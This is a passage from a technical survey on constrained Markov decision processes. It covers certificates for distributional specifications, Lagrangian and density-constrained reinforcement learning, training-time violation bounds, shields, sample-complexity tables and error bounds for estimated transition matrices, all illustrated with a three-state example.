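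Every distribution-dependent policy that succeeds has such a pair (R, I). The set of distributions that the policy visits can serve as I, and the number of steps left as R. As before, the algorithm uses only linear functions and inequalities. It is sound and relatively complete for stationary policies and runs in PSPACE. Unlike the 2023 version, it also handles strict inequalities in H and can prove that a policy works from every initial distribution in a polytope.

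The experiments use robot swarms on grids. At least 90% of the robots must reach the goal, with never more than 10% in the restricted cells. One inequality in I was enough each time. The table gives the time the solver took, with a limit of ten minutes:

| Grid | Reachable states | Checking a given policy | Finding a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 4 | 7 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 3 × 5 | 11 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
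| 5 × 4 | 15 | under 1 s | 1 s |
| 8 × 8 | 32 | 1 s | no answer |
| 20 × 10 | 88 | 2 s | no answer |

The method also proved the required properties of the PageRank and drug models. For the largest grid, setting up the constraints for a given policy took another 68 seconds, which Akshay and colleagues attribute to using a general algebra package.

The successful checks are only modest evidence for certificates, because all of these grid tasks have a single known start. For a fixed policy, the designer can compute μ_1, μ_2 and so on until the swarm reaches the goal, and that calculation is already a complete proof. Linear programming is also an easier way to find a plan from a known start, and it solved the 17 × 16 grid of Gao and colleagues in under five seconds. Certificates are worth the extra effort when the policy must be stationary or work from many starts, but the experiments on finding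 stationary policies used at most 15 states.

### Requirements that recur forever

Some requirements have no final step, such as "at least 90% of the robots are at the charging station again and again". *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) extends the method to all omega-regular specifications, which are the requirements that a Büchi automaton can express. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine with some accepting states. At each step it reads which inequalities μ_t satisfies, and the run meets the specification if the machine can visit accepting states infinitely often.

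The certificate again consists of an invariant and a ranking function, but both now depend on the automaton's state as well as on μ. The ranking function must fall by at least 1 whenever the automaton is not in an accepting state, but it may rise to any value when the automaton is in one. The automaton therefore visits accepting states infinitely often.

In the paper's example, "always b" must bring the share of B to at least 0.249 infinitely often. While the automaton waits for this, the ranking function is

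1 + 250μ(A) + 750μ(C).

A step changes it by 1000μ(B) − 250, which is below −1 whenever B has less than 0.249.

The threshold of 0.249 is deliberately just below B's limit of 1/4. For a threshold of 1/4 − m, the same construction needs coefficients proportional to 1/m. With a threshold of exactly 1/4, the requirement still holds from the uniform start because B's share keeps oscillating around its limit. But no linear ranking function can prove this. Near the limit the distribution barely changes between steps, so no linear function of it can keep falling by 1. This is another form of the difficulty at the boundary of H.

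Certificates of this kind exist for every distribution-dependent policy that meets its specification. Such policies are sufficient for safety, but not always for the specifications considered here. Suppose all the mass starts in a hub, from which the controller can send it left or right, and it returns to the hub one step later. The specification requires all the mass to be on the left infinitely often and on the right infinitely often. A controller with memory can meet it by alternating. A distribution-dependent policy fails because it sees the same distribution each time the mass is in the hub, so it always makes the same choice.

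Like its predecessors, the algorithm is sound, runs in PSPACE, and finds a stationary policy with a linear certificate whenever both exist and the invariant is allowed enough inequalities. It also ends with a sentence in the existential theory of the reals, so Meiburg's bound applies to it as well as to the reach-avoid version.

Akshay and colleagues report 20 experiments, all of which succeeded using an invariant with a single inequality. Most took less than 20 seconds. The slowest took about five minutes to find a policy for a 5 × 5 grid in which at least 90% of the robots must be in a target cell infinitely often. A similar task on a 4 × 4 grid took ten seconds.

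Four of the 12 experiments repeated with two inequalities ran past a five-minute limit. The floor of 1/4 on C needs two inequalities even with only three states, so the longer run times matter for small systems too.

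## Meeting the constraint when the transition probabilities must be learned

The procedures so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. If they are unknown, a learner can estimate them from data and solve the occupancy program for the estimated MDP, or it can adjust a penalty until the policy it is training stays within the limit. Both approaches depend on random data, so their guarantees usually hold only with high probability. Some guarantees apply to a policy drawn at random from the whole training run, some to the final policy, and a few to every policy the learner runs.

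### Raising and lowering a penalty

Most methods for constrained reinforcement learning are penalty methods of the kind already described, called Lagrangian or primal-dual. After each policy update, the learner raises the penalty rate λ if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. With a cap of 0.15 on ρ(B) and a step size η, the update of λ is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(ρ(B) − 0.15)).

In the three-state example, let the objective be ρ(C), with start state A, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. Starting from λ = 0, each round of "always b" raises λ by about 0.117. After 15 rounds λ has passed 18/11, so the learner changes to "always a" and λ falls by 0.15. From then on the learner switches between the two policies. The average over the rounds approaches the cap, but whenever training stops, the last policy either breaks the cap or never visits C. With a smaller step size, λ stays closer to 18/11, but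 the learner still switches.

This is why the standard guarantees cover only a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that running the mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random. The constraint then holds on average over the draw, but the policy drawn may violate it badly.

One remedy is to add a small reward for randomness in each state. The best policy for each λ is then unique and changes smoothly with λ. In the example, the probability of b in A falls continuously from near 1 to near 0 as λ passes 18/11, so some λ produces the policy with p ≈ 0.276.

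The guarantee applies to the final policy, whose reward is within order ε of the optimum and which exceeds each limit by at most order ε. If the learner solves the modified problem accurately in every round, it needs about 1/ε² evaluations of the policy gradient, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it instead makes only K policy updates per round, after a careful initialisation, the exponent of 1/ε rises from 2 to 2 + 3/2^K, which is 3.5 for one update, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three.

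These rates assume that each policy is evaluated exactly and that some policy strictly satisfies every limit. Many earlier results for the final policy also required every state to have positive starting probability, which is not the case when the process starts in A. Lu and colleagues remove that requirement, but their final policy can still violate a limit by an amount of order ε, so a designer who wants no violation has to train against a tighter limit.

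### A multiplier for every state

A distribution constraint often limits many states at once. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each state its own cap and floor on density, which they define as Σ γ^t μ_t(s). This is ρ(s)/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 a cap of 0.15 on ρ(B) becomes a cap of 1.5. Each state s has a multiplier σ₊(s) for its cap and σ₋(s) for its floor. The algorithm repeats three steps:

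1. Add σ₋(s) − σ₊(s) to the reward in each state and train a policy with any standard method.
2. Run the policy for N episodes and estimate the densities. A visit to s at time t adds γ^t/N to the estimate for s.
3. Raise σ₊(s) where the density is above its cap and lower it, but not below zero, where the density is under the cap. Treat the floors in the same way.

The algorithm stops when the policy satisfies every limit and exactly meets each limit that has a non-zero multiplier. For a finite MDP, the problem is the occupancy program with a cap and a floor on each state. The learner does not need a separate value function for each limit, which is the practical advantage.

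Qin and colleagues tested the method on electric vehicles in a model of Manhattan with 1,024 road junctions and 137 charging stations. Each vehicle had to reach its goal without running low on energy, and the density at each station had to stay below a cap. Their method kept the densities under the caps, whereas three standard constrained-learning algorithms exceeded some of them. All four methods met the energy requirement. The caps do not limit how many vehicles are at a station at any one moment, because density is a discounted sum over time.

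By the paper's convergence theorem, the multipliers end up within a constant times √(ε/μ) of optimal ones if each policy update comes within ε of the best possible value and the objective is strongly convex with modulus μ (a measure of its curvature). The theorem does not directly bound how far the returned policy exceeds a cap. It also does not cover training, during which Qin and colleagues saw occasional violations in the early rounds. The usual objective is linear in ρ and has no curvature, so the designer must add a term that supplies some. Without that term, the algorithm would never stop in the three-state example if each update returned a deterministic policy, because "always b" exceeds the cap and "always a" leaves it unused while the cap's multiplier is positive.

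### Aiming for the boundary

Fan and colleagues proved that, for discounted costs, every constrained optimum uses the whole budget when every unconstrained optimum exceeds it. Their algorithm builds on this result. At each update, it removes the part of the reward gradient that would change the cost and follows what remains. It also adds a step along the cost gradient, proportional to the distance from the budget, which moves the policy's cost towards the budget from above or below.

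In the three-state example, the policy has only one parameter, p. Any change in p that raises the reward also raises the cost, so none of the reward gradient remains, and the push alone moves p to 0.276.

By the theorem, the cost converges exactly to the budget, from above or below, if the gradients are exact, the steps shrink suitably and the cost gradient never vanishes. Over T updates of a fixed size proportional to 1/√T, the average squared distance from the budget is of order 1/√T. Intermediate policies may exceed the budget. If the policy parameters converge, they converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the best reward at that cost, which need not be the global optimum.

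None of this covers the version that Fan and colleagues ran, which estimates gradients from samples and uses PPO, a common algorithm for training neural-network policies. On one simulated navigation task, this version earned more reward than two competing methods and stayed closer to the budget, but a single task is weak evidence for ranking the methods in general.

### Limits on violation during training

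A bound on total violation during training can still allow large violations in single episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) sums the signed excess over the limit across all K episodes and sets a negative total to zero, so episodes below the limit can cancel episodes above it. A learner that alternates between "always a" and "always b" has an average ρ(B) of 0.133 and counts as having no violation of the 0.15 cap under this measure, although every second policy has a ρ(B) of 0.267. The statistical part of the paper's bound grows like √K, so its contribution per episode shrinks as training goes on.

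Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee that covers every episode. Their learner needs a policy with a known cost strictly below the limit. In each episode, it computes a promising new policy and the highest cost it could have under any transition probabilities consistent with the data. If that highest cost exceeds the limit, the learner tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode to choose between the two policies. Suppose the limit is 0.15, the known policy costs 0.05 and the new one might cost up to 0.25. The learner then chooses each with probability 1/2, because the average of 0.05 and 0.25 is 0.15.

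With high probability, the expected cost of every episode, calculated before the coin toss, is therefore within the limit. But in half of the episodes in this example, the system runs a policy whose expected cost may be 0.25. For a population, the guarantee is much more useful if each member tosses a separate coin, because a common toss assigns everyone the same policy.

A limit may apply to a single time step, such as a cap on the probability of state B at step 7. A designer can set one such limit for each step to enforce a constraint at every step of the episode throughout training. After T episodes, the bound on the lost objective value is proportional to 1/(slack² √T), so halving the known policy's slack requires 16 times as many episodes for the same bound.

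If the known policy's cost is uncertain, the learner first runs that policy until the cost estimate is good enough. If no safe policy is known, Li and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant. The zero-violation guarantee also covers the policy built from the average occupancy measure of all episodes, but the algorithm defines this average using the true transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. The learner can obtain the same average without them by drawing one of the episodes' policies at random and following it, including its coin toss.

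Another approach is to put a shield between the policy and the system to overrule risky actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that if some probability of failure is acceptable, no shield can both guarantee that failure stays within the limit and avoid interfering with every safe policy. Suppose a run goes to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a fatal action, and failure may have probability at most 1/2. A policy may take the fatal action in one of the states but not in both. A shield observes only the state that the run reached, so it cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. The paper's shields also require a known model.

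### How many samples the constraint costs

The clearest sample bounds assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Vaswani and colleagues treat discounted problems with one limit. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, treat episodes of fixed length with many limits, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) treats long-run averages. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

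| Problem | Violation allowed | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| discounted | up to ε | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| discounted | none | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| episodes of L steps | up to ε | S²AL³ / ε² |
| long-run average | none | SA(B + W) / (ε²ζ²) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the permitted loss of reward, and ζ is the largest slack any policy can have. In the discounted rows, ε refers to total reward, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). In the last row, B bounds the time a run spends in transient states, and W bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward in the long run.

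If small violations are acceptable, learning with a discounted constraint takes almost no more samples than learning without one, since the first bound matches the known one for MDPs without constraints. Ruling out violations multiplies the bound by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). For the cap of 0.15 on ρ(B), the policy "always a" has the most slack, 0.15 in occupancy or 1.5 in discounted total, so ζ = 1.5 and the factor is about 44.

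Vaswani and colleagues prove that the extra samples are necessary in the worst case. An error of about ε(1 − γ)ζ in the estimated cost can make the optimal policy look unsafe, and avoiding that policy can reduce the reward by ε. The learner must therefore estimate the cost to that accuracy. It also solves the estimated problem with a slightly tighter cost limit. Their guarantee applies to the mixture policy.

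With several limits, the relevant slack is that of a single policy that meets them all. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the margin this way, and its guarantee is also for the mixture. Suppose the designer adds a floor of 0.24 on ρ(C) to the cap of 0.15 on ρ(B). Each limit alone allows a slack of at least 0.15. But ρ(C) is always 18/11 of ρ(B), so no policy has a slack above 0.0021 in both. If the number of samples needed grows with 1/ζ², as it does for a single limit, the factor of 44 becomes more than 230,000.

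The number of limits matters much less, because it appears only inside a logarithm in the bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues. For three states, two actions, 100 steps and 99% confidence, going from one limit to 100 raises the bound by 24%. An estimated MDP may have no safe policy even if the true one does, so their algorithm searches over all transition probabilities consistent with the data.

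Bounds that assume a simulator do not count violations made while collecting data. On a real system, some states may be hard to reach or too dangerous to sample. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues give a second algorithm that learns from data collected by running its own policies, but it also allows violations of up to ε.

### Checking every step with an estimated chain

A designer may also want to know whether a fixed policy meets an every-step constraint when its transition matrix M is known only through an estimate M̂. Suppose that each row of M is within ε of the same row of M̂ in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Let μ_t be the true distributions, μ̂_t the ones computed with M̂, and e_t = μ_t − μ̂_t. Both sequences start from the same known μ_0, so e_0 = 0. After that,

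e_{t+1} = e_t M̂ + μ_t (M − M̂).

The last term is a weighted average of the errors in the rows, so its ℓ1 length is at most ε. For the other term, let τ be the contraction coefficient of M̂, which is half the largest ℓ1 distance between any two of its rows. The entries of e_t sum to zero, and multiplying such a vector by M̂ reduces its ℓ1 length to at most τ times what it was. The length of e_{t+1} is therefore at most τ times the length of e_t, plus ε. Adding up the contributions of all earlier steps gives, for every t,

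‖μ_t − μ̂_t‖₁ ≤ ε(1 + τ + τ² + ...) = ε/(1 − τ).

The bound does not grow with time, because the effect of old errors gradually fades. The error in any single state's share is at most half the bound, since the errors across all states sum to zero. The designer can compute τ from the estimate.

Suppose the estimate is exactly the matrix of "always b". Its rows for A and B don't overlap, so τ = 1 and the single-step bound is useless. But two steps shrink any existing error to at most 3/4 of its size, because the rows of M̂² are (0, 0, 1), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and half the largest ℓ1 distance between them is 3/4. Two steps also add at most 2ε of new error, so the ℓ1 distance never exceeds 2ε/(1 − 3/4) = 8ε. The share of any one state is therefore off by at most 4ε.

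With a uniform start, the designer knows C's share at step 0 exactly. From step 1 on, the lowest estimated share is 11/24, at step 3, which is 5/24 (about 0.208) above the floor of 1/4. The true policy is therefore safe forever if ε is at most 0.052.

The ℓ1 error of a row is twice the largest error in the estimated probability of any set of next states. With three states, there are six sets to consider. By Hoeffding's inequality, after n samples the estimate for a given set is too high by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). The probability that at least one of the three rows has an ℓ1 error of ε or more is therefore at most 18 exp(−nε²/2). This bound falls below 1% at about 5,530 samples per state.

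A designer can reduce this number in two ways:

- Adding up the exact contraction coefficients of M̂, M̂², M̂³ and so on replaces 4ε by about 2.2ε, which cuts the requirement to about 1,700 samples per state.
- States A and B each have only one successor. If about 220 samples from such a state all lead to the same place, they already establish its row to within 0.052.

Chains that move slowly between states or have many states require far more data. If a two-state chain switches states with probability 0.001 at each step, an error of ε in each row can shift the long-run shares by as much as 250ε. With 1,000 states, the same argument involves about 2^1000 sets for each row, so reaching an ε of 0.05 takes about 560,000 samples per state.

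### Why to tighten the limit during training

Together with the hardness of every-step checks, these results suggest another reason for a margin, though this is an inference from separate results, none of which proves it. Fan and colleagues' argument also works for long-run averages if each stationary policy has a single recurrent class. If the long-run limit is binding, every optimal policy's long-run distribution then lies on the boundary of H, where the convergence cut-off disappears and the Positivity-hard cases arise. The margin there is zero, so when the probabilities are estimated, the error bound cannot prove safety however small ε is. A learner that uses all of its budget therefore tends to produce policies whose safety at every step is hard to check.

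The inference is about risk and does not apply to every instance. Some boundary cases are easy, such as "always b" with a cap of 0.5 on C. Under a discounted limit, the discounted average lies on the boundary, but the long-run distribution may be on either side. For the policy with p ≈ 0.276, the long-run distribution is slightly outside H.

As with a known model, the remedy is to use a tighter cap than the real one. Suppose the real cap on B is 0.15 at every step and the estimated MDP is the three-state example. The designer maximises the long-run share of C under a lower cap and starts the system from the resulting policy's fixed distribution. The table gives the number of samples needed for each of the four state-action pairs to prove with 99% confidence that the real cap always holds. Since the count covers all state-action pairs, the designer may choose the policy after seeing the data.

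| Cap used in training | Long-run share of C | Margin | Samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.145 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 1,110,000 |
| 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 283,000 |
| 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 77,000 |

Doubling the margin cuts the data needed to just over a quarter and doubles the loss in C. The tightening built into the zero-violation algorithms is too small for this purpose. For long-run averages it is εζ/32, where ε is again the permitted loss of reward. With ε = 0.02 and ζ = 0.15, it is less than 0.0001, and a margin that small would require about three billion samples per pair.

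If the system cannot start from the policy's fixed distribution, the designer still has to plan the first few steps separately.

### What neural-network policies lose

In a large or continuous state space, a neural network usually represents the policy, and several of the guarantees no longer apply. The occupancy program is linear in ρ, but reward and cost are complicated functions of the network's weights, so training can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Fan and colleagues note that the best policy in a restricted class is guaranteed to use the whole budget only if the class can match the true constrained optimum.

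Results for the final policy need a policy class that is nearly rich enough. Lu and colleagues extend their result to policies built from a fixed list of features. To keep the rate of 1/ε^3.5, the error from the limited features must be of order ε⁴, or about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1 if we ignore constants. The extension does not cover neural networks that learn their own features. Averaging is also harder with these networks, because a mixture requires storing many of them and averaging their weights does not average their occupancy measures.

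The every-step bound fails in a continuous space because it needs an estimate of every row of the transition matrix, and a learner may never visit the same state twice. Without those estimates, the designer cannot compute the contraction coefficient and so cannot prove that the constraint holds at every step.

The designer can still check a finite number of steps by running the trained policy many times. Suppose a cap applies to one set of states for 1,000 steps. With 14,400 fresh, independent runs, the designer can be 99% confident that the estimated share of runs in those states is at most 0.02 too low at every step. If every estimate is at least 0.02 below the cap, the cap holds throughout. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the state space or the network, and doubling the number of steps adds only about 870 runs.

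In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) aim to keep whole runs safe, since constrained-MDP methods control safety only on average. They train a network to predict the system's next state and use held-out data to put error intervals around its predictions. They then compute every state the system could reach within those intervals over K steps. If all these states are safe, a run stays safe for K steps with at least the chosen probability. A 95% guarantee also caps the total probability of being in an unsafe state at 5% at each step up to K, but does not cover later steps.
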